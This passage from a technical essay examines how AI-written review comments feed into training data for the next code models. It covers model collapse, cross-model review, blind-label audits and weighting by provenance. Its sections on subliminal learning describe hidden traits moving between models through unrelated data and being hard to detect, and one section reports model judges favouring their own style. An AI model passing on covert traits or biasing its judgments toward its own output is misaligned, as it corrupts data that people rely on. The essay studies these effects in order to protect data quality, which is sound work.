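Results for code are more pessimistic. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) repeated Shumailov and colleagues' procedure on 50,000 Python samples and found similar degradation. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) added a review step in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*. They retrained each of four code models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, for five rounds on 5,000 of its own programs per round. One version kept every program. Others kept only programs that compiled, only programs that were long enough and not too repetitive, or only the quarter that the model itself rated highest. The table shows results for two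 of the models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems with tests.

| Share of problems solved | Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | SantaCoder, MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 37.2% | 58.2% | 17.1% | 29.4% |
| After five rounds, no filter | 4.3% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 1.9% |
| After five rounds, code had to compile | 9.8% | 12.7% | 7.9% | 3.4% |
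| After five rounds, model rated its own code | 12.2% | 7.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

Every version of every model ended far below its starting point. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs a check from outside the model. They prove the extreme case. If the model generates program c for task x with probability p(c | x), and the reviewer accepts it with probability r(x, c), the accepted programs have the distribution

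q(c | x) = p(c | x) r(x, c) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the overall acceptance rate for the task. If the reviewer is equally likely to accept everything the model tends to write, r(x, c) equals Z(x), the two cancel, and q is the same as p. The review then changes nothing, whether the reviewer accepts 20% of programs or all of them.

The experiment supports this conclusion only weakly. The model's own rating gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, and the outside checks were very simple. A compiler would accept the fix that silently shortens the list of ids to 100. In a further test, the team filtered for programs that ran and replaced 5% of the data with fresh, verified examples. The model kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% without the fresh data and 36% with no filter. These results are too erratic to show much about the value of any one filter.

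Much of the damage may also come from the training procedure. About four fifths of SantaCoder's total decline on HumanEval+ occurred in the first unfiltered round, before any feedback could build up. Retraining the model on human-written code for the same number of steps would have shown how much of that loss came from the synthetic data, but Song and colleagues did not include this among the regimes they compared.

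### How the assumptions fit code review

| Assumption in the research | Situation in code review |
|---|---|
| New data replace the old | Mostly false. Old pull requests remain available, but they don't cover new libraries and practices |
| People keep adding data unaffected by models | Less true each year, since reviewers read drafts and bot comments |
| A verifier removes bad output | Partly true. People select comments, and tests check some fixes |
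| The inputs stay the same | False. Models now write much of the code under review |
| A model trains on its own output alone | False. Public projects contain the work of many people and several companies' models |

These differences make a full collapse unlikely. Model developers can keep the old human data, and code that fails its tests rarely gets merged. Song and colleagues had neither protection, because they trained their models in each round only on newly generated programs that nobody had tested for correct results.

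The protections are weaker for comments than for code. Tests can catch a broken fix, but they don't show that a reviewer should have asked for a limit on the ids and nobody did. Developers can reject needless draft comments, but when no model proposes a comment, they have no draft to select. It is therefore more plausible that reviews will gradually cover less than that their quality will suddenly drop, and the gradual change would also be harder to notice.

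### Claude and Codex review each other

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second company's model can catch what the first one misses. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5, since superseded, wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. Both models then reviewed each model's solutions. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and returned a final program, which the researchers checked with hidden tests.

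| Author of the draft | Passed without review | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

The experiment by Xiang and colleagues offers little evidence that a rival model can find mistakes that the model that wrote the code can't. Codex repaired 21 of the 33 failures in its own drafts, far more than we would expect if it could not detect its own mistakes. Claude repaired 26 of them, but Claude is also the stronger programmer, and a reviewer that ignored the draft and solved the problem afresh would have done about as well. Claude's own drafts failed on only ten problems, and each reviewer fixed three of them. Xiang and colleagues warn that they cannot separate the effect of which model reviews which from the difference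 in skill.

In at least one of the repairs, Claude only removed formatting marks around Codex's solution that had kept the test program from reading it.

When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, 16 of its rewrites changed whether the program worked, and 13 of those broke a working program. In one, Codex replaced a correct method for finding a moving median with a different data structure that failed. A builder who used these reviews as training data and treated every revision as an improvement would teach the next model to make harmful changes like these. Running the tests before and after each revision would catch them, at least for code that has good tests.

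These were self-contained contest problems, but combining different models was also no better than running one model repeatedly in the earlier test on real pull requests.

### Judges that favor their own style

Models also help decide which examples enter a dataset. Song and colleagues cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that language models recognize their own writing and give it higher scores. A model with this preference would keep more comments and fixes from its own model family, and the next model in that family would train on them.

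One of Song and colleagues' filters shows how the preference could reinforce itself. It selects programs by how predictable they are to the model, which is a nearly direct measure of familiar style. Over the five rounds, the share of SantaCoder's programs that passed the filter rose from 16.7% to 23.5%, while its MBPP+ score fell from 14.3% to 3.2%. Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate rose similarly, from 17.6% to 23.6%, but StarCoder2's stayed at about 24%.

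Commercial judges are far more capable than these models and are given instructions about quality, so they may show this preference less. But when a product uses one model family to draft a comment, write the fix and mark the comment as resolved, that family has three chances to favor its own style. No study seems to have measured how often a judge accepts a bad fix for a real review comment because a related model wrote it.

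### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Research on subliminal learning suggests that a model can pick up another model's habits from its training data even after the examples that show those habits are deleted. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a "student", a copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student sometimes began to name cats as its favorite animal.

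Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested how robust subliminal learning is. They trained each student model on 10,000 number sequences, then asked it 50 questions about favorite animals, 100 times each. Without training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%. The rate rose this much only when the questions came with the same standard introduction ("You are Qwen…") that the student had seen in training. With no introduction, it was about 13%.

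The effect also depended on the training method and the model. LoRA saves compute by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The transfer was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when the researchers updated all the weights. The effect appeared in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile artifact. If they are right, it should matter less to a large developer that updates a whole model than to a company that uses LoRA to adapt an open model to its own review history.

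Newer work suggests that a teacher model's wording can also pass to a student. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) took a teacher that preferred certain images and trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's numerical labels for an unrelated task. It then compared the models' descriptions in 334 cases where the teacher, the student and a control student had all chosen the same image. With the animal names removed, the student's wording was closer to the teacher's in 168 cases, the control's was closer in 71, and the rest were ties. More training data from the teacher could strengthen the transfer. In review data, a similar process could pass on a model's phrasing even if the dataset's builder had deleted every comment on the model's favorite subjects.

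Such traces are hard to find without knowing which model wrote the text. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, compared the average meaning of suspicious texts with that of clean ones and matched the difference against a list of topics. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.83 at identifying the hidden topic when they knew which model had written the texts, and 0.46 when they didn't. Someone examining AI-drafted comments under human names usually wouldn't know the model. They also found that different models seem to express the same bias in different words, so a list of one model's telltale terms may not help find traces of another.

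In all of these studies, the researchers planted the trait on purpose, and none used code reviews. The studies show that filtering by subject can miss such a trait, but not that ordinary review preferences pass between models this way.

### When learning from another model helps

Human reviewers miss a lot, which makes the human rate h, the standard used so far, an imperfect target. If reviewers notice a security flaw in 40% of the changes that contain it and a strong model notices it in 80%, training the next model to match the human rate would make it worse. In the earlier test on real pull requests, the best AI reviewer found almost two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. A weaker model trained on those findings would learn about real bugs that the human comments don't mention.

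Human review data also have gaps that a model could fill. Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that the poor examples in current datasets encourage models to write fluent text that sounds like a review even when the code change doesn't support any particular comment. A strong model could write a specific, checkable comment for each of these changes, or state that none is needed.

No published study seems to isolate the effect of training a weaker model on a stronger model's code reviews. The nearest evidence is about writing code. Song and colleagues recount that Magicoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, solved 70.7% of HumanEval after training on problems that a GPT model had composed around snippets of real code. In their own tests, Code Llama, a model of the same size, started at 32.8%, though the two setups are not strictly comparable. Magicoder's training was a single step from a stronger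 model to a weaker one, not a loop, and it started from human code.

The gain depends on knowing which reviews are correct. When Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, hidden tests could separate the 26 repairs from the 5 new faults. A comment about readability has no such test, so the builder has to trust the stronger model or ask a person. The strongest model also has no better model to learn from, so its training has to rely on tests, people or what happens to the code in use.

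### The loop on real reviews

No study seems to have measured the whole cycle on real review data, in which AI writes drafts, people select from them, AI makes fixes, and a retrained model writes the next drafts. Song and colleagues come closest, but their models wrote short programs for benchmark problems, and they used automatic filters instead of human reviewers.

The quantities in the illustrative calculation are mostly unknown too. The AI share α is easy to estimate for bot accounts but unknown for comments under human names, which are the comments a builder keeps after filtering out bots. Measuring how far people drift toward the model would require testing the same reviewers without AI over several years, ideally alongside others who had never used it.

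The skew δ would be the easiest to measure because it does not require running the loop. A company with a review model could compare the issues raised in its training comments with those the finished tool raises on the same code changes. The difference for each issue is one round of skew from training and from how the tool chooses what to post. Comparing the tool's drafts with the ones reviewers accept would add the skew from human selection. Companies that run these tools already have the data for both comparisons.

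## Recovering independent human judgment

To measure how far its review tool has shifted its reviewers' judgments, a company needs judgments from people who hadn't seen the tool's output. Ordinary review histories don't show which judgments those are, and detectors make too many errors to pick them out afterward. The company can record more during reviews, have some people review without AI, or go back to reviews from before AI tools existed. It can also check whether comments are correct, which doesn't show whether they were made independently but is all that matters for some datasets.

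### Recording how a comment came about

It is easiest to learn where a comment came from while the reviewer is writing it. Asking later works badly. Programmers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) had trouble separating AI-generated code from their own even within a single project. A review tool can avoid the problem by storing each draft, when it appeared, any edits or rejections, and where the fix came from. The three invented records in the table all end with the same posted comment, "Please put an upper bound on the number of ids."

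| Field | Reviewer found the problem | Reviewer checked a draft | Reviewer posted a draft at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own note | 10:02, "no limit on ids, remember the outage" | None | None |
| AI drafts appeared | 10:09 | 10:02 | 10:02 |
| Draft on this point | None | "No upper bound on ids" | The same words as the posted comment |
| Activity before posting | Reopened the note | Opened the database code for four minutes | None |
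| Edits to the draft | – | Reworded as a request | None |
| Other drafts rejected | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Comment posted | 10:11 | 10:07 | 10:02 |
| Origin of the fix | Developer | Agent, edited by the developer | Agent, unedited |

In the first record, the reviewer noted the problem seven minutes before the tool displayed anything, and none of the drafts mentioned it. A builder can use this comment to teach a model what people notice. The second comment began with the model, but the reviewer read the relevant code and rejected three other drafts, so it is a reasonable example of a checked claim. The third record shows no sign that the reviewer checked the comment.

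Some tools already store much of this. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) uses logs from a coding assistant with more than 10,000 installations. The logs contain each suggestion, whether the developer accepted it and how the developer then changed it. Maddila and colleagues describe an interface at Meta that archives an AI patch when the developer applies or discards it, and lets reviewers leave feedback on it.

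The Agent Trace specification from Cursor could supply a common format for labeling code. It labels ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can store a fingerprint of the code so that the label still applies when someone moves the lines. But "mixed" covers both AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited, which a dataset builder would want to separate. The specification has no fields for review comments or for when a person saw a draft, so a review tool would have to add them.

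The record must also survive the project's normal workflow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that losing provenance in an ordinary merge leaves "a confident but incomplete history", and recommends labeling the smallest unit that will survive. If a project squashes its commits, for example, the review tool could attach the record to the pull request instead.

Even a complete log can't show what the reviewer was thinking. The reviewer in the first record might have asked a chatbot in another window at 9:55. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a tool that helps experts assess clinical trials. Its developers can count how often experts change the model's answers, but they acknowledge that this doesn't reveal whether seeing the answers influenced the experts. A log can identify comments that came before a draft better than it can measure how a draft influenced later ones.

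### Privacy and reasons to misreport

A log this detailed also shows how fast people work and how often they disagree with a tool their employer paid for. Reviewers who expect a manager to see it may leave a file open for four minutes without reading it. A company could keep the log out of performance reviews, replace names with pseudonyms, and delete the timings after establishing whether the note came before the draft. It should keep the tool's name, which Kimi-Dev may have lost when it removed signatures to protect developers. Rejected drafts can quote private code, so a company may be able to publish only the resulting category, not the log.

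People may also hide AI use to protect their reputations. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, tested whether AI use lowers reviewers' ratings, with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each reviewed the same four pieces of code, randomly labeled by whether the author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. The AI label did not detectably change ratings of the code or the author's competence. An earlier study at a Chinese technology company had found that engineers who used AI were rated 9% less competent, but reviewers who used AI themselves showed almost no bias. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to generate code.

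Honest disclosure therefore seems to carry little penalty where nearly everyone uses AI, though some participants may not have noticed the label. Butler and colleagues tested disclosure by people who wrote code, and a reviewer who admits that a model drafted a criticism may face a different reaction. Reviewers could also have a reason to misreport their AI use, for instance if a company rewards it or pays more for "independent" comments. A reviewer could then save an empty note before opening the drafts. Comparing the note with the posted comment would catch the crudest cases.

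### Blind review of a random sample

A log can't show what a reviewer would have concluded without the draft. To learn that, a company has to withhold the draft from some reviewers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 online workers chose themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, for quotations from community discussions, with five workers for each quotation. A majority of the five chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had proposed when they worked without seeing its proposals, and 81% to 87% when they saw them first.

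The assisted labels also made GPT-4 look much better. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Agreement among the workers rose too, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem. The tasks were subjective and the workers had no special expertise, so experienced programmers may well be better at resisting bad suggestions.

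Suppose a builder has 20,000 review comments and wants to know how many are valid. Labelers see the code, the comment and a model's verdict, and judge 80% of the comments valid. The builder then draws 400 comments at random and gives them to other labelers, who see only the code and the comment. After saving an answer, these labelers see the model's verdict and can record a second answer without overwriting the first.

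| 400 audited comments | Blind label: valid | Blind label: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted label: valid | 256 | 60 |
| Assisted label: invalid | 12 | 72 |

The assisted labelers accepted 316 of these comments (79%), and the blind labelers accepted 268 (67%). To correct the figure for the whole collection, the builder subtracts the average gap in the sample from the assisted average:

corrected rate = (1/N) Σ Aᵢ − (1/n) Σ (Aⱼ − Bⱼ)

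Here N is the number of comments, n is the number audited, A is the assisted label and B is the blind one, with 1 for valid and 0 for invalid. The result is 80% − (79% − 67%), or 68%. The builder can also add one point to the blind rate of 67%, because the assisted labelers marked 79% of the sample valid, compared with 80% of the whole collection.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine a large set of machine predictions with a small set of trusted measurements. They note that survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator. Assisted human labels can replace the predictions because the method assumes nothing about how good the predictions are.

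### How certain the corrected figure is

The 95% interval is approximately

corrected rate ± 1.96 √(s²(A − B)/n + s²(A)/N),

where s² is the variance of the quantity in parentheses. The first term covers the chance that the 400 audited comments had an unusual gap, and the second covers the chance that the 20,000 comments are themselves unusual. In the example the variances are about 0.166 and 0.16, so the interval is 68% plus or minus 4.0 points. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 400 audited comments.

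Using only the blind labels would give 67% plus or minus 4.6 points, so the 20,000 assisted labels add very little precision. Assisted labels can even reduce precision. If the assisted labelers had accepted 110 comments that the blind ones rejected, and rejected 62 that the blind ones accepted, both percentages would stay the same but the margin would grow to 6.3 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight that reduces the influence of the predictions, here the assisted labels, when they are inaccurate.

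A builder who subtracts 12 points and then treats the collection as 20,000 human labels will report a margin of error of about 0.6 points, which is far too narrow. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against this shortcut and against relying on agreement scores. In the example, the assisted and blind labels agree on 82% of comments, which sounds reassuring despite the 12-point gap.

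That paper gives a more realistic case with 860 student essays on four topics. Six AI judges met a common standard for "substantial" agreement with human raters. Yet their scores showed a highly significant difference in quality between the topics, while the human ratings showed none. A correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic removed the false difference. A company that compares two teams' comments could find a similar false difference if the AI rates one team's style more generously.

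### Why the sample must be random

The correction assumes that the gap in the audited comments is typical of the rest. Suppose a fifth of the comments concern design, and assistance raises their acceptance by 40 points but raises acceptance of the others by only 5. The average gap is 12 points. If the overall acceptance rate is 80%, a builder who audits only design comments because they look doubtful will subtract 40 points and report that 40% of all comments are valid. One who audits only the easy comments will report 75%. Letting busy reviewers decline audits can cause the same problem, since they will probably decline to audit the difficult comments.

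The builder can still audit design comments at a higher rate than others, as long as every comment has a known chance of selection above zero. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weights each audited item by one divided by its chance of selection. If the builder audits 200 of the 4,000 design comments and 200 of the other 16,000, each audited design comment represents 20 comments and each of the other audited comments represents 80. Weighting would bring the gap from 22.5 points back to 12.

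Gao and colleagues use this freedom to send people the items whose human label is hardest to predict. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, their method needed about 870 human labels to reach the precision that the best competing method reached with 1,100. It also lets a builder check the result continually and stop when the interval is narrow enough. With an ordinary 95% interval, choosing when to stop by looking at the results raises the error rate above 5%.

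An audit also goes out of date. If the company installs a new drafting model in June, the gap the audit measured in January may no longer apply. The correction only gives a rate for the whole collection, so the builder can't use it to decide which comments to remove from the 16,000 that the assisted labelers accepted.

### What blind reviewers miss

The 68% is an estimate of how many comments unaided people would accept, which may differ from how many are valid. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators looked for statements that reveal something about the speaker, and saw a model's answers only after giving their own. An expert later corrected the labels on a set of disputed cases. Judged against those corrections, most of the labels people had applied were right, but they had often missed about half of the cases where a label belonged. In one such case, the model flagged "this doesn't look vegetarian"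 as suggesting a vegetarian speaker. The 60 comments that only the assisted labelers accepted could likewise include some where the model pointed out a real problem that the blind labelers overlooked.

Showing the model's verdict afterward helps find these cases, but people don't always use it well. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) reports that radiology readers who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer over the task. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarizes similar research, in which deciding first protected people from bad advice but made experts less likely to use good advice. A third person could settle the 72 disagreements in the example with evidence from the code, but this would not correct any comments that both groups judged wrongly.

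Blind labels also reflect human prejudice. In the Microsoft experiment, engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its author was described as junior. An audit should therefore hide the author's job title as well as the AI's assessment.

Some labelers will consult AI, so their labels won't be blind. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk et al., 2026) reports discarding 54 of 97 responses to a survey of software professionals as AI-generated, based on signs such as completion time and leaked prompts. The survey was shared on social media, where cheating is easier than in a supervised audit, but experts also use AI openly. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of research papers, and one explained, "I checked the validity of this item using Claude Code." That may have been a sensible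 way to check a claim about code, but it makes the answer unsuitable as a blind label.

Judging existing comments can't recover comments that nobody made. For that, some reviewers have to review whole pull requests without AI and see the drafts only after they finish. These reviews would supply the human rate, h in the earlier calculation, at least for common issues. They are slow, since an unaided review of even a small program took 42 minutes in the GPT-4 experiment. They also can't remove habits that reviewers have already learned from AI.

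### Weighting comments by their origin

Logs and audits give a builder an alternative to deleting every comment that involved a model. In training, each example can count in proportion to how much human judgment it contains:

L = −Σ wᵢ log P(commentᵢ | codeᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of example i. Suppose a collection has 10,000 comments that people found themselves, 5,000 checked drafts and 35,000 bot comments. With equal weights, the first group supplies 20% of the training signal. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, it supplies 62.5%. In the earlier calculation, a skew of one percentage point per round would then add up to 1.6 points instead of 5. These weights are invented, and a company would have to test different ones on a blind sample.

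*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* gives some theoretical support for this approach. Models trained on a mix of newly collected real data and synthetic data don't collapse if the real data's weight is above a threshold. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tried a version for text of unknown origin. They trained a detector to estimate the probability that a person wrote each text, adjusted its estimates to be less overconfident, and used them to decide which texts to sample for training. This prevented collapse in two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and improved them when there was enough human text. Estimates for short review comments would be much less reliable, so a logged record of who or what wrote each comment is a better basis for the weights.

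*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) reports a less encouraging experiment on passages about financial risk, where a detector could tell human from generated text almost perfectly. Over three rounds of retraining, the researchers chose generated passages either by their source or by a score from a separate model. The two methods picked different passages. Neither was consistently better at slowing the decline of the retrained models, so knowing the source of an example doesn't establish that it is useful.

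Separating the parts of a review triple may be a safer use of provenance. If a person found the problem and an agent fixed it, the builder can use the comment to teach reviewing and exclude the fix from the data on how developers write repairs. If a bot found the problem and a developer rejected its suggestion and chose a different fix, the builder can keep only the fix. This saves a lot of human work that a filter on whole pull requests would discard. However, each part needs its own record, and a wrong record will put model output in the group that the builder trusts most.

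### Reviews from before AI tools

Builders can also use public reviews from before 2021, when little of the text could have come from a language model. These reviews are plentiful and easy to obtain, though builders still have to remove comments from older kinds of bots.

The main weakness of older review comments is that they can be out of date. A reviewer in 2018 might have asked for code that also runs on Python 2, which lost official support in 2020. The same reviewer would have had no reason to ask whether text from a web page could mislead an AI agent. A model trained too heavily on these comments would enforce rules that teams have dropped. Current models have probably seen much of this public material already, so training on it again may teach them little.

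Old reviews are more useful as a baseline when the builder also has a current blind sample. Suppose requests for tests make up 6% of comments in old reviews, 9% in today's blind reviews and 15% in today's assisted ones. The 6-point gap between blind and assisted reviews is an estimate of the effect of assistance. The 3-point rise from old reviews to blind ones reflects changes in code and working practices, possibly including habits people picked up from AI. Without the blind sample, the builder might attribute the whole 9-point rise to AI drafts.

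Cleaning can also bring a model's preferences back into data written entirely by humans. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model writes its own ideal review comment for a code change, then grades the human comment on qualities such as conciseness. The model can use its own comment as a reference when grading. A dataset builder who keeps only the highest-graded comments may therefore end up with the human comments that most resemble the model's. Keeping the rejected comments and having people grade a random sample of them blind would show what the filter removed.

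### Evidence from running the code

Some comments can be tested without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. For the user-lookup function, a developer could send 40,000 ids and check that the program rejects the request with an error. The original code and the agent's fix that silently returns 100 accounts both fail this test, while the developer's own fix passes. If the team agrees that an error is the right response, a test that fails before the repair and passes afterward is strong evidence that the comment described a real problem and the repair solved it.

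Later changes can bring a problem back, so Alenezi proposes storing the test result with a list of the functions and settings the test relied on, and rerunning the test when any of them changes. In simulated project histories, this gave the same verdicts as testing every version, with 34% fewer test runs. With tests written from the review comments alone, it caught 88% of the defects that came back. The method saves time mainly on slow tests, because for very fast ones the record-keeping took longer than the testing it avoided.

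A later bug report or revert can add evidence that the original tests missed, but the builder has to wait for it.

### Expert checks and CRJudgeBench

Where no test exists, experts can check the comment's claim. In *CRJudgeBench*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark this way to find out whether AI could take over the checking. They used rules and a language model to filter 76,190 comments from popular Python projects down to 48,027. Checking all of those by hand was impractical, so they took 1,031 comments from the ten projects with the most stars. Three Python experts judged 764 of them technically correct and 65 incorrect, and excluded the rest as unsuitable.

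Because 65 errors were too few, the team made 370 more by altering correct comments. In 130 they reversed a statement, for example changing "These imports are not used" to "These imports are used". In 88 they changed the name of a function or other code element, and in 152 they attached the comment to the wrong part of the pull request. The experts confirmed that each altered comment was wrong.

The test set has 229 correct and 130 incorrect comments. Each AI judge could search the project before deciding. Pan and colleagues also trained their own judge, Sentinel, from a smaller open model. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol had the right answer and suggested what Sentinel should look up next, without revealing the answer.

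| Judge | Correct comments accepted | Incorrect comments caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting every comment | 100% | 0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.4% | 9.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% | 11.5% | 67.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.7% | 20.8% | 70.5% |
| Sentinel | 98.7% | 37.7% | 76.6% |

The general models did only slightly better than a judge that accepts everything. The scoring was also lenient, since a judge got credit if it noticed and corrected the error while working, even if it then approved the comment. Sentinel caught more errors but still missed over 60% of them.

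In a dataset of 1,000 comments with 80 wrong ones, roughly the rate among the real comments that the experts judged, GLM-5.3 would remove about 17 wrong comments and 12 correct ones. This would lower the error rate from 8% to 6.5%, while Sentinel would lower it to 5.2%. These estimates assume that real errors are as easy to catch as those in the benchmark. However, 85% of the benchmark's errors are artificial, such as reversed sentences, and these may be easier or harder to spot than a reviewer's misunderstanding.

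The benchmark was designed to measure correctness, and its comments are not a sample of independent human judgment. Pan and colleagues removed bots by username, which would leave in any AI drafts that people posted as their own. They also excluded comments that can't be assessed from the project's records alone. This could exclude a correct warning based on an outage that only one reviewer remembers.

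### When correctness is enough

Some builders will object that identifying human judgment is unnecessary, because a correct comment is useful whoever wrote it. For reproducible bugs, they are largely right. If a test shows that a program crashes on an empty list, an AI comment about the crash is as good a label as a human one. AI reviewers also find many bugs that people miss, so throwing out these comments would make the next model worse for no benefit.

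But checking comments one at a time can't reveal what is missing from the whole collection, such as a request to limit the number of ids. Kleene's reproduction test addresses this more directly than a correctness check because it keeps the points a model failed to raise. Human origin matters here because people have information and interests that the models lack. A builder who filters only for correctness should therefore at least compare the topics covered with those in a blind sample.

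For other labels, a person's own view is what the builder is trying to collect:

| Claim in a comment | What could settle it | Is a verified AI label enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "This crashes on an empty list" | A test before and after the fix | Yes |
| "This import is never used" | A search of the code | Yes |
| "40,000 ids will overload the database" | A load test | Yes, if someone thinks to run one |
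| "Fix this before the release and leave the rest" | The team's priorities | No |
| "Rejecting long lists is worth breaking an old script" | The risk the team will accept | No |

No test can establish that a team would rather break a script than risk another outage. A model may predict that preference correctly, but the builder can only confirm the prediction by asking the team. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues suggests that people who have just read the model's recommendation may mostly repeat it when asked. Many comments combine a claim that a test can check with one that depends on the team's preferences, such as a comment that reports a bug and argues for delaying the release because of it.

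An answer given after reading an AI draft sometimes records a reviewer's considered view better than a blind answer given beforehand. For example, a maintainer may consider unlimited requests harmless, then sensibly change their mind after reading an AI draft about database load. A company that has stored both answers can train on the second and compare it with the first to measure how often drafts change people's minds. To learn whether the drafts' reasons persuade people or people simply follow the tool, the company could include some drafts with deliberate errors in a supervised trial. Reviewers who change their answers as often for these drafts as for correct ones are not exercising much judgment of their own.
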